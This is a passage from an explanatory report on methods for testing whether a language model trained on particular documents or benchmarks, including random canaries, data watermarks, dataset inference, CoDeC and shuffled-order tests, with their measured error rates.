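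This matters less to a developer than to an author in court, as with the forum post that quotes a benchmark question. But a positive result would mislead the developer if the model had only seen a lot of writing about the benchmark's subject.

### Choosing the text at random

Suppose that a publisher makes a list *X* of possible strings, picks one at random and puts it in a document. Later, a tester computes the model's loss on every string in the list and ranks them from lowest to highest. The test returns "seen" if the published string is among the *k* lowest. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on its false positive rate as follows:

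1. Take any model trained without the published string, whose training did not depend in any way on which string the publisher picked.
2. The model's losses put the strings in some order, and at most *k* strings can occupy the first *k* places.
3. Whatever that order is, the publisher was equally likely to have picked any string in the list. The chance of having picked one of those *k* is therefore at most *k* divided by the number of strings, written |*X*|.
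4. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over all the models that the supplier might have trained.

The result is

FPR ≤ *k* / |*X*|

If the publisher picks one of 1,000 equally likely strings and the test requires that string to rank in the top 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. Requiring first place lowers the limit to 0.1%. A string the model never saw may happen to rank high, but the publisher is unlikely to have picked that one. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the corpus or train any models.

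The list can be too long to rank in full, as with the billion nine-digit numbers. The tester can then draw 999 alternatives at random and rank the published number among the resulting 1,000, which gives the same 1% limit.

The calculation fails if the publisher did not choose at random, or if the choice affected other texts in the corpus. It would fail for "Harry Potter" even if Rowling had chosen the name at random, because other texts repeat it. It probably works for a meaningless string hidden in a web page's code, since hardly anyone will read or repeat the string. A publisher who wants to convince somebody else should also deposit the list and the chosen string with an independent party, to show that the choice came before the test.

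### How many copies does it take?

The limit applies only to false positives. The test's power depends on how well the model memorised the string, and one copy in the training data is rarely enough.

Researchers call a string planted for this purpose a canary. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted canaries in public-domain books that went into the corpus of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. Another language model generated the strings, and each book received copies of only one. The researchers divided CroissantLLM's loss on each string by a reference model's loss, then compared the results with those for similar strings that they had left out. These are the AUCs:

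| Length of string | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Training included each book twice, so the model saw every string twice as often as the table shows. Even the best AUC is too low for reliable detection of a single canary. Less predictable strings were somewhat easier to detect. Among the 100-token strings with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least.

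In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) spread one random mark across a collection of documents. The mark can be a string of random characters or a pattern of lookalike letter substitutions, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Readers can't see the substitutions, but they change the tokens. As in the rank test, the tester compares the model's loss on the real mark with its losses on random alternatives.

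To test this on a large model, Wei and colleagues looked for strings already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They used hashes, effectively random strings that software uses to identify files and that people often paste into technical forums. At a false positive rate of about 5%, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than 90 times. One 128-character hash gave an extremely strong result after 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 to give strong results.

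BLOOM is over 100 times the size of CroissantLLM, which may explain much of the difference. In Wei and colleagues' own training runs, adding more unmarked data weakened detection in a 70-million-parameter model but barely affected one with 410 million. The placement of the copies probably matters too. Two hashes appeared many times in BLOOM's corpus but gave weak results, and Wei and colleagues found that they were repeated many times within the same document. Meeus and colleagues put all the copies of each string in one book. A publisher with several hundred pages would probably do better to put one copy on each page.

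These tests need log-probabilities, which many closed models no longer return. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a test that needs only generated text. The dataset's owner secretly selects pairs of words at random and uses them to mark the dataset. The tester collects many texts from the model and measures how often pairs of words appear together. If the results for the selected pairs differ from the original data more than the results for other pairs do, the test counts this as evidence of training. Random selection limits false positives, as it does for canaries.

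Zhang and colleagues also recommend watermarks that make a secret set of words slightly more common. They note that testers can detect these watermarks when as little as 5% of the training text carries them, but 5% of a pretraining corpus is far more text than any benchmark contains. Another proposal, *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026), reports a likelihood ratio of 73 to 1 for a 7-billion-parameter model at a canary injection rate of 10%, meaning the evidence would be 73 times as likely if the model had trained on the data as if it had not. That figure comes from a simulation, not a trained model, so it is weak evidence that real models would memorise the canaries.

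### What happens when the supplier cleans the data

Suppliers usually remove repeated text from their data. Removing duplicate documents leaves most canaries in place, because the text around them differs. But some suppliers also remove repeated passages within documents, commonly those of 50 tokens or more, according to *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024). That would remove the repeats of a 100-token canary, the length that worked best in CroissantLLM. A 32-character hash is short enough to survive, but needs more copies.

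Shilov and colleagues therefore tried making each copy slightly different. They trained CroissantLLM further on 100 books, each with ten copies of a 100-token string. The AUC was 0.90 when the copies were identical and 0.87 when each new copy had four tokens replaced. With 32 tokens replaced, it was 0.68, still higher than the 0.59 for a single copy. Four evenly spaced replacements were enough to get past a 50-token filter. The method might work less well in pretraining, because these books contained only 8.7 million tokens and were the last data the model was trained on.

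Other kinds of cleaning may be less of a threat. Meeus and colleagues found that their canaries survived filters based on simple rules or on how predictable the text was. They also hid a canary in an invisible part of a web page, and a standard web crawler collected it. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier could remove either of their marks, and a supplier that wanted to disguise its data could delete a canary and keep the rest of the document.

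### Benchmark identifier strings

Many benchmark authors openly publish a fixed canary. The best known is in BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of language tasks. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that each task contains the same long hexadecimal identifier. Suppliers can exclude documents that contain it, and anyone with text-only access can ask a model to recite it.

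The forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that have reproduced a canary string. The string's identifier is far too long to guess, so if a model had no web search and the string was not in the prompt, at least one document containing it was almost certainly in the training data.

That document may not have contained any benchmark questions. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the model's reliable recitation that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, but the string alone cannot support this. Other benchmarks have included the BIG-bench string in their own identifiers, and some blog posts about AI evaluation contain it too, so the choice of string did affect other texts on the web. The model's recitation is strong evidence that the corpus contained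 some document with the string, but much weaker evidence that it contained the BIG-bench answers.

Google's filtering shows why the difference matters. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Google's Dave Orr confirmed the company does not filter by canary and uses other methods to exclude benchmarks. The post argues that those methods are weaker, since Google may miss benchmarks it did not think to exclude. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google removes text containing benchmark questions whether or not a canary is present. If so, Gemini 3 Pro could have learned the string from a blog post without seeing any of the questions. Conversely, a supplier that filters only by canary would exclude the official files but keep a forum post that copied the questions and answers without the string.

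### Who can use a mark?

Marking works for people who control a document before anyone else can collect it, such as publishers of new benchmarks and laboratories that release hazardous material for safety research, like questions about dangerous viruses. A benchmark publisher could put the public identifier in every file and add a secret random string to the pages with answers. A positive result for the secret string would be much better evidence that the model was trained on the answers, if the string appeared on enough pages for the model to memorise it.

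A downstream developer would need the publisher's help, because only the publisher knows the secret string. The publisher could run the test for the developer or reveal the string, but once the string is public, suppliers can remove it from future corpora.

Marking can't help with copies already in circulation, or with the ordinary toxic text that people post on forums. It also can't help a developer find documents poisoned by a stranger, because the stranger chose the wording and the developer knows neither the planted string nor a list of equally likely alternatives to rank it against.

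### Evidence short of proof

Zhang and colleagues intend their standard for accusations, and they accept membership inference for other purposes. Researchers can use membership inference to evaluate privacy protections on models they train themselves, because they can also train models without the data in question. People trying to recover training data can use it to pick out promising passages from a large set of generated text before checking them by hand. A false positive then wastes some of their time but doesn't lead to a false accusation.

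Banaei and colleagues also see a use for evidence that could not support an individual accusation. In their experiment with OLMo 2 1B, they paired similar documents and flipped a coin to choose which of each pair to insert. They then compared the resulting model with the official version, which had the same training apart from the inserted documents. This is very close to the comparison that outsiders lack.

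In 85.4% of 4,832 pairs of new documents that the model saw at most once, the inserted document became more predictable relative to its partner. With one threshold for all documents, the main test detected only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. It detected 52% of StackExchange posts when they had their own threshold. Banaei and colleagues conclude that evidence about most single documents is too weak for an accusation, but that a few dozen documents can support a claim about a whole collection if the comparison is fair.

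For some decisions, a developer doesn't need proof. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a StackExchange post containing a benchmark answer was in the corpus. A flag from a test with 52% power and a 1% false positive rate would raise that chance to about 85%. That is a good reason to ask the supplier about the benchmark or to write new questions, and neither would do much harm if the flag were wrong.

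With a closed model, however, the developer would have to take both error rates from an experiment on an open one, and Zhang and colleagues object to doing that. If the real false positive rate were 5%, the same flag would raise the probability to only 54%. The power would probably be lower too. When Banaei and colleagues replaced their near-identical comparison model with an earlier public checkpoint, the average detection rate with separate thresholds for each type of document fell from 16.5% to 2.8%.

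## Is it easier to detect a whole dataset than a single document?

A whole dataset is easier to detect than a single document if the tester has a comparable set of unseen texts. Dataset inference pools weak evidence from hundreds or thousands of texts, so it can detect training data that tests of single documents miss. But pooling also magnifies small differences between the two sets that have nothing to do with training. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct.

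### What pooling does to a weak signal

Suppose a membership score has a standard deviation of 1, and training on a text shifts its score by 0.18 on average. The AUC is then about 0.55, which is too low to be useful for one document. But a tester with *n* members and *n* non-members can compare the average scores of the two groups. Chance differences between averages shrink as the groups grow. Measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference), the gap is

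*t* = *d* × √(*n*/2)

where *d* is the average shift, here 0.18. With 100 texts in each group, *t* is about 1.3, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. With 1,000 texts in each group, *t* is about 4, which chance would produce about once in 30,000 trials.

The same arithmetic applies to differences that training did not cause. If the non-members are newer, and therefore slightly harder to predict, their scores might also differ from the members' by 0.18. The p-value would be just as small even if the model had seen neither group, and more texts would make the wrong answer look more certain.

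### LLM Dataset Inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They found that no single membership score worked on every kind of text. A score based on replacing words with synonyms did well on philosophy papers but had an AUC below 0.5 on medical abstracts. Their method therefore combines 52 scores and learns how much weight to give each one.

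Their running example is an author who suspects that a model trained on a published book and who still has unpublished drafts. The test has four steps:

1. The tester takes passages from the book (the suspect set) and from the drafts (the reference set), and randomly divides each set into parts A and B.
2. The tester computes all 52 scores for every passage in the A parts.
3. A linear regression learns to predict from these scores whether a passage is suspect, labelled 0, or reference, labelled 1. Scores that help to separate the two sets get larger weights.
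4. The tester applies the same weights to the B parts. A t-test then checks whether the suspect passages have a significantly lower average than the reference passages.

The B parts are necessary because a regression with 52 scores can usually separate the A parts by luck, and the combination of scores it uses is unlikely to work as well on new passages. Maini and colleagues count a p-value below 0.1 as a detection, which allows a false positive rate of up to 10% even when the comparison is fair.

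They tested the method on Pythia models and the Pile. With 1,000 texts, it detected the training portion of all 20 subsets they tried on the 12-billion-parameter model, often with p-values of 10<sup>−30</sup> or lower. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. The method gave no false positives when they compared two halves of the held-back text. On the same data, Min-K% had an AUC close to 0.5 for single texts, so pooling texts made a large difference.

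The method needs the model's loss on each text, so seeing only the model's output text isn't enough. It also needs a reference set that comes from the same source as the suspect set and that nobody else has. Less polished drafts may not qualify.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed that a reasonable-looking reference set can fail. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a Pythia model (trained the finished model further) on 450 of them. They then ran LLM Dataset Inference on other posts the model had not seen, using more unseen posts as the reference set. The method wrongly returned "seen" in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or lower, even though a classifier given only the text could hardly tell the tested posts from the reference posts (AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59).

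Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to each post having its own subject and vocabulary. They took between 5 and 25 passages from each post, and the gap between the groups tended to widen as they took more. A t-test treats 25 passages from one post as 25 independent pieces of evidence, so a chance difference between a few posts can appear statistically significant.

### Generating the reference set

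Zhao and colleagues' alternative, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses a reference set written by a language model. Simply paraphrasing the suspect texts with GPT-4 models did not work. A classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because the paraphrases overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

They got much closer by generating only the ends of short passages. The tester cuts the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tunes another language model, the generator, on some of them. Given the beginning of each remaining passage, the generator writes a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set, and the generated endings, which the audited model cannot have trained on, become the reference set. The classifier's AUC fell to 0.52.

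Because pooling would magnify even that difference, the method also trains two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses membership scores from the audited model. If the audited model trained on the real endings, its scores should help the second classifier outperform the first.

Suppose the text-only classifier gives a generated ending a 0.55 probability of being generated and the real ending 0.47, a gap of 0.08. The combined classifier gives them 0.60 and 0.42, a gap of 0.18. The extra 0.10 is evidence of training, and a t-test checks whether the combined classifier's gap is larger on average over many pairs. Generated text tends to be simpler than human writing, which lowers its loss, so the method restricts the weights so that a low loss can count only as evidence for training.

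In tests of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 16 subsets of the Pile, the p-value was below 0.05 for every training portion and above 0.05 for every held-back portion. But four held-back portions had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the threshold of 0.1 from LLM Dataset Inference would have produced four false positives.

### CoDeC: do more examples help?

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, avoid the need for a reference set by comparing the model with itself. Their method, CoDeC, measures each text's average log-probability twice, once on its own and once after another text from the same dataset:

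Δ(*x*) = log-probability of *x* after another text − log-probability of *x* alone

CoDeC score = share of texts for which Δ(*x*) is below zero

They give two examples from a Pythia model. The first is a GSM8K problem the model had not trained on, about the number of pupils in a class. Most of the problem's words became more likely when a problem about tickets for a ball game came first. The second is a physics abstract from arXiv that was in the training data. Nearly all of the abstract's words became less likely after another physics abstract.

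Zawalski and colleagues explain that a model learns a dataset's style and format during training, so another example adds little information and can disrupt its recall of memorised wording. If the model was not trained on the dataset, the example provides new information about its style and format.

Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a strong sign of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence of it. On models with public training data, their method's AUC was 0.999, compared with 0.896 for zlib and 0.757 for loss. Each dataset counts as one item, so 0.999 is the chance that a random seen dataset scores above a random unseen one. The unseen datasets were all published after the training data, so differences in date could have contributed to the separation. But scores rose above 90% whenever they fine-tuned a model on a dataset, whether or not it had been in the original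 training data, so the method does respond to training.

Training on similar data can also raise the score. Fine-tuning on shortened questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, led to high scores on the full questions. Some unseen news articles and product reviews scored as high as 60%, probably because web corpora contain so much similar text. Zawalski and colleagues therefore say that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the corpus.

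A low score doesn't prove that a dataset was absent from the training data either. Larger models tend to score lower, and a 253-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA stayed below 20% on every benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat and reasoning made it prone to ending the text and starting a dialogue. Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

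### Methods that need only text

All three methods need log-probabilities. Two others, both from 2025, work from generated text but involve fine-tuning.

*Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CatShift, a test that a developer can use only if the supplier allows fine-tuning of the audited model itself. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and measures how much its continuations of the rest change, then does the same with a dataset that the model has certainly not seen. Xiong and colleagues expect a larger change for data from the original training, because fine-tuning revives what the model had learned. On a small Pythia model, CatShift detected 15 of 22 training subsets with no false positives. On GPT-3.5, it separated a group of books thought to be in the training data from a group thought not to be, at a cost of about $156 per dataset.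 The test still depends on finding an unseen dataset that makes a fair comparison.

The other method needs no special access to the audited model. In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune local models on the suspect dataset, keep copies that were not trained on it, and check which group's answers are closer to the audited model's. Their examples are sets of instructions and answers for fine-tuning, which models are often trained on several times. After three training passes over one such set, GPT-3.5 answered "What is a verb?" with a close copy of the answer in the data. A pretraining corpus would usually leave much weaker evidence in a model's answers.

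### Counting the words that change

A newer text-only method requires no fine-tuning at all. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapt CoDeC's idea by checking whether examples from the same dataset change the model's top choice for the next token. The tester gives the model the true text up to a certain point and records the next token, first without the examples and then with them. There are three possible outcomes:

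- **Helped.** The model was wrong without the examples and right with them.
- **Hurt.** The model was right without the examples and wrong with them.
- **No flip.** The examples did not change whether the model was right.

The contamination score is the share of flips that hurt:

*S* = hurt / (hurt + helped)

In one patent from the Pile, the examples hurt a Pythia model's predictions at 11 positions and helped at 2, so *S* was 0.85. In a patent from 2025, they hurt at 1 position and helped at 10, so *S* was 0.09.

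Only about 10% of positions flip, so checking every position, or a random selection, wastes most of the queries. Lau and colleagues instead choose positions by comparing the texts before they query the model. For each document, they use 100 tokens from each of the three most similar documents in the dataset as the examples. They then look for places where the document repeats a run of tokens from the examples.

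Suppose the examples contain "how many apples does Anna have left" and the document contains "how many pears does Anna have left". If each word is one token, the longest shared run ending at the last word is "does Anna have left", which is four tokens long. The run ending at "Anna" is two tokens long, and "pears" has no match. The method skips the first ten tokens of the document, discards runs shorter than two tokens, and queries the 16 positions with the longest runs.

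At these positions, the examples reveal the most about the next token, so a model that doesn't know the dataset has the best chance of improving. The method matched random selection with about a third as many queries. A dataset of 100 documents needs at most 3,200 queries, since the tester queries 16 positions per document twice each.

Lau and colleagues tested the new method on 11 open base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. Its AUC was 0.952 for whole datasets but only 0.780 for single documents, so pooling again helped a lot. CoDeC, which used log-probabilities, had almost the same AUC for whole datasets, 0.961. SimMIA, the text-only method that samples one word at a time, reached 0.674.

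They also set the threshold for each model using only the other models' results, as a tester of a closed model would have to. The method then detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. CoDeC detected 110 and also wrongly flagged 9.

The unseen datasets were again newer than the training data. A classifier that used only the text had an AUC of 0.718, so differences between the datasets could explain some of the method's success. To find out how much, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned 14 models on random selections from 16 newer datasets. Because the selections were random, date and subject could not be used to tell which datasets a model had been fine-tuned on. The AUC was 0.858 for their method and 0.951 for CoDeC. Zlib's AUC fell from 0.759 in the main test to 0.550.

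In another check, they fine-tuned a Pythia model on GSM8K, on a set of programming problems called MBPP, on both, or on neither. A text classifier can separate these datasets perfectly, but the contamination scores followed the training:

| Model fine-tuned on | Score for GSM8K | Score for MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K only | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| MBPP only | 0.07 | 0.64 |

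These are good reasons to think the score measures exposure to the data. But the model had just been trained for four passes over a small dataset, which would leave a much stronger trace than one pass during pretraining.

### The test on commercial models

Lau and colleagues then tried the method on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For comparison, they used text from 2026 that the models were unlikely to have seen, including Reddit posts and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The whole experiment cost at most $133.

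The Claude results were unusable. The method requires the model to continue a document, so Lau and colleagues used prefill to put the document in the model's reply. But about 93% of the replies without examples were still in the voice of an assistant, and the correct next token appeared only about 1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.00 on one set of maths problems, but this came from three flips in a single document. Newer Claude models reject prefill, so testers can't repeat the experiment on them in this form.

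The other three models did continue the text, but likely training data did not stand out:

| Dataset | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Legal texts | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Reddit, 2026 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| AIME, 2026 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Wikipedia is almost certainly in all three models' training data, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on it than on either set from 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores look more promising, but the margins of error for Wikipedia and the Reddit posts overlap. The comparison is also uncertain because the developers of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have not published training cutoffs, so those models may have seen some of the text from 2026.

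Lau and colleagues think the models' ability is part of the problem, because examples can help only where the model would otherwise be wrong. A strong model already predicts most unseen text correctly, so the examples flip fewer predictions from wrong to right than they would for a weak model, and the score depends on a handful of positions. They suggest using harder text, but unless that works, the method will probably become less useful as models improve.

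### Three methods and 335 results

Zarzecki and colleagues tested LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC in conditions closer to a real audit. They used datasets the size of a benchmark, and 21 of their 25 models had gone through further training to follow instructions. These are the numbers of correct results in the three tasks where they knew the right answers:

| Method | Subsets of the Pile | Benchmarks | Specialised data | Total |
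|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |
| All | 56 of 96 | 34 of 51 | 111 of 188 | 201 of 335 |

According to the study's own labels, the model had not trained on the text in 220 of the 335 cases. A tester who always answered "not seen" would therefore have been right more often than the three methods were, without ever detecting any training data. A high count of correct results can thus be misleading.

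The first task compared the training and held-back portions of four subsets of the Pile, using 2,000 texts from each and four sizes of Pythia. LLM Dataset Inference had a fair reference set here and made only four errors, all on the subset of ordinary web pages. Maini and colleagues had detected that subset, but they used 52 scores. Zarzecki and colleagues used only a few scores and learned their weights from fewer texts.

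Post-Hoc Dataset Inference did not detect any of the 16 training portions, and it wrongly flagged the held-back Hacker News posts at all four model sizes. With only 2,000 texts to learn from, the generator wrote unconvincing endings, which the text-only classifier recognised with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. The endings were also 128 tokens long, although Zhao and colleagues had found that short passages worked better.

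Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the test with endings that Zhao and colleagues had released, which came from a generator trained on nearly all of each subset. The text-only AUCs fell to around 0.55, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. There were no false positives this time, but the method still missed 9 of the 16 training portions. A typical benchmark contains far too little text to train a generator this well.

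CoDeC labeled every portion "seen", so it was right only about the half that were in the training data. On the smallest model, web pages scored 0.88 if they were in the training data and 0.84 if they were not. For proceedings of the European Parliament, the held-back portion scored 0.96, higher than the 0.92 for the portion used in training.

**Benchmarks.** The second task used three sizes of OLMo 2. According to Zarzecki and colleagues, these models had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, but not on its test questions or on either set of questions from MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions at all three sizes, but it also wrongly flagged the MMLU and DROP training questions at all three. It probably detected differences in difficulty or style between the training and test questions. Its correct results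 on GSM8K are therefore weak evidence that it can detect training data, since it may well have flagged those questions even if the models had not trained on them.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference looks best in this task, with 13 of 15 results correct, but it returned "not seen" 14 times, and only three of the 15 cases were in the training data. CoDeC's score for the GSM8K training questions fell from 0.86 on the smallest model to 0.17 on the largest. On both larger models, the unseen test questions scored higher than the training questions.

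The third task, on specialised data, would matter most to the developer of the medical helpline. It included seven medical models and two sets of medical exam questions. LLM Dataset Inference detected the training questions from one set in four models and missed those from the other set in all seven, with no false positives.

The same task covered 11 Polish models and the data for their later stages of training. LLM Dataset Inference flagged one of these datasets for adjusting models to human preferences in all 11 cases, including five base models that had not reached that stage. CoDeC often gave similar scores to training and held-back text from the same dataset, as it had on the Pile.

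A fourth task, not counted in the 335 results, covered models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is not public. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K, and it had lower CoDeC scores than the others. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably did not train it on the GSM8K training questions. This is weak evidence because the other tasks produced misses and false positives, but it would be a good reason to ask all three companies whether they trained on those questions.

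### Telling a corpus from a split

CoDeC did poorly here but reached an AUC of 0.961 in Lau and colleagues' experiments, which gave it a different task. Lau and colleagues compared whole collections, such as the Pile's patents or forum posts, with other collections that appeared later, while Zarzecki and colleagues compared two parts of the same collection, only one of which was in the training data. The studies agree where they overlap, as Zarzecki and colleagues also found that CoDeC scores on Pythia were much higher for text from the Pile than for benchmarks the model had never seen.

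A model that trains on a million forum posts learns how people write on that forum, so it also gets better at predicting posts from the forum that it never saw, as happened with the arXiv papers in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. This makes the forum easier to distinguish from an unrelated collection, but it also makes it harder to tell which of the forum's posts the model saw. Lau and colleagues' random selections do not settle whether a test can separate seen from unseen documents within a dataset, because each model saw either some of a dataset or none of it.

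Which task matters depends on the developer's concern. A developer worried that a model learned from a forum full of threats may only need to know that the corpus contained very similar text. With a benchmark, the developer needs to know which split the model was trained on, because suppliers may legitimately train on the questions published for training, but training on the test questions makes the score meaningless.

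A publisher could make that distinction easier to test by writing twice as many questions as the benchmark needs and keeping a random half private. As long as the questions were independent of one another, unlike passages from the same blog post, the private half would give LLM Dataset Inference the kind of reference set it had in its original experiments. The tester should run the model on their own computers if possible, because private questions sent to the model's supplier could end up in the next model's training data.

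## How can a developer tell whether a benchmark was in the training data?

A benchmark with no private half still gives a developer more to test than ordinary text does, because its questions have a published order, fixed wording and correct answers. Tests that use the order or wording can add to the evidence from dataset inference and CoDeC, and a positive result is sometimes very strong evidence. But these tests easily miss a benchmark that the model saw translated or paraphrased. For most developers, comparing the model's score on the benchmark with its score on new questions of the same kind is more useful, because it shows how far to trust the published score.

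### Does the model prefer the published order?

People usually download a benchmark as a file with the questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should find it no more likely than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test:

1. The tester joins the questions together in their published order and computes the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text.
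2. The tester shuffles the questions *m* times and computes the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. The tester counts the shuffled versions that the model finds more likely than the published one. Call this number *k*.

The p-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the published order beats all of 99 shuffles, *k* is 0 and *p* is 1/100, or 0.01. If four shuffles beat it, *p* is 0.05. The reasoning is the same as for ranking a random canary, but nobody has to plant a canary.

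With 99 shuffles, *p* cannot fall below 0.01, and reaching a much smaller value would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into about 50 runs of consecutive questions. For each run, they compare the log-probability of the published order with the average over shuffled orders. They then use a t-test to pool the differences across runs.

They tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained from scratch on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most of about 1,000 questions. The test missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For the sets that appeared 10 or more times, the p-values were about 10<sup>−11</sup> or lower. In a further experiment, they found that reliable detection required about four copies.

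The p-value is wrong if the published order is not arbitrary. A file may number its questions or group those about the same passage, and a model could assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the file. Oren and colleagues ran into this problem with MMLU, which consists of 57 separate files. Their test flagged 14 of the files for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical papers. They suspect that the questions in those files are not in random order.

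The test also needs log-probabilities, and it detects only copies that keep the benchmark's published order. It would miss a forum post with one question and its answer, or a copy of the benchmark that the supplier had shuffled.

When Oren and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and other open models on eight benchmarks, they found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on ARC, a set of science questions, which they considered borderline because they had run dozens of tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and found evidence that several had contaminated the instruction-following versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Those results are convincing only if the benchmarks' files are in arbitrary order.

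### Can the model finish the question?

A tester with text-only access can show the model the first part of a question and see whether it supplies the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. One problem asks for how many positive integers *n* greater than 1 it is true that 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power. Given only the part before 2<sup>24</sup>, Qwen2.5-7B correctly supplied the rest, then solved the problem. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B made up a different question.

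The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100 problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

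The last two sets are newer than all three models. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B could guess how unseen maths problems end, it should have completed some of those too. Its failure to do so, along with the contrast between the model families, makes it very likely that Qwen2.5's training data contained many of the older problems.

It is less clear whether the training data also contained the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 60% of each problem, but a model that can fill in the rest of a problem may then be able to solve it without having seen the answer.

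The comparison with newer questions matters more when the tester reveals more of each problem, because some endings are then easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Llama completed 10% of the problems exactly, even though none of them can have been in its training data.

The contamination had already misled researchers. Several teams had reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made Qwen2.5 better at MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen2.5 recall problems it had memorised.

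Wu and colleagues entered the partial questions as plain text, without the formatting that marks a user's message. This is easy with a downloaded model but harder with closed models that reject prefill. For those, a better variant is TS-Guessing, in which the tester hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed hidden options much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This suggests contamination. But the models could also guess some options in the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so older benchmarks might just have more predictable options.

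Benchmark authors can make text-only tests more reliable by preparing the benchmark before release. *DyePack* (2025) adds specially marked questions, whose answers are chosen at random, so that a tester can calculate the exact false positive rate.

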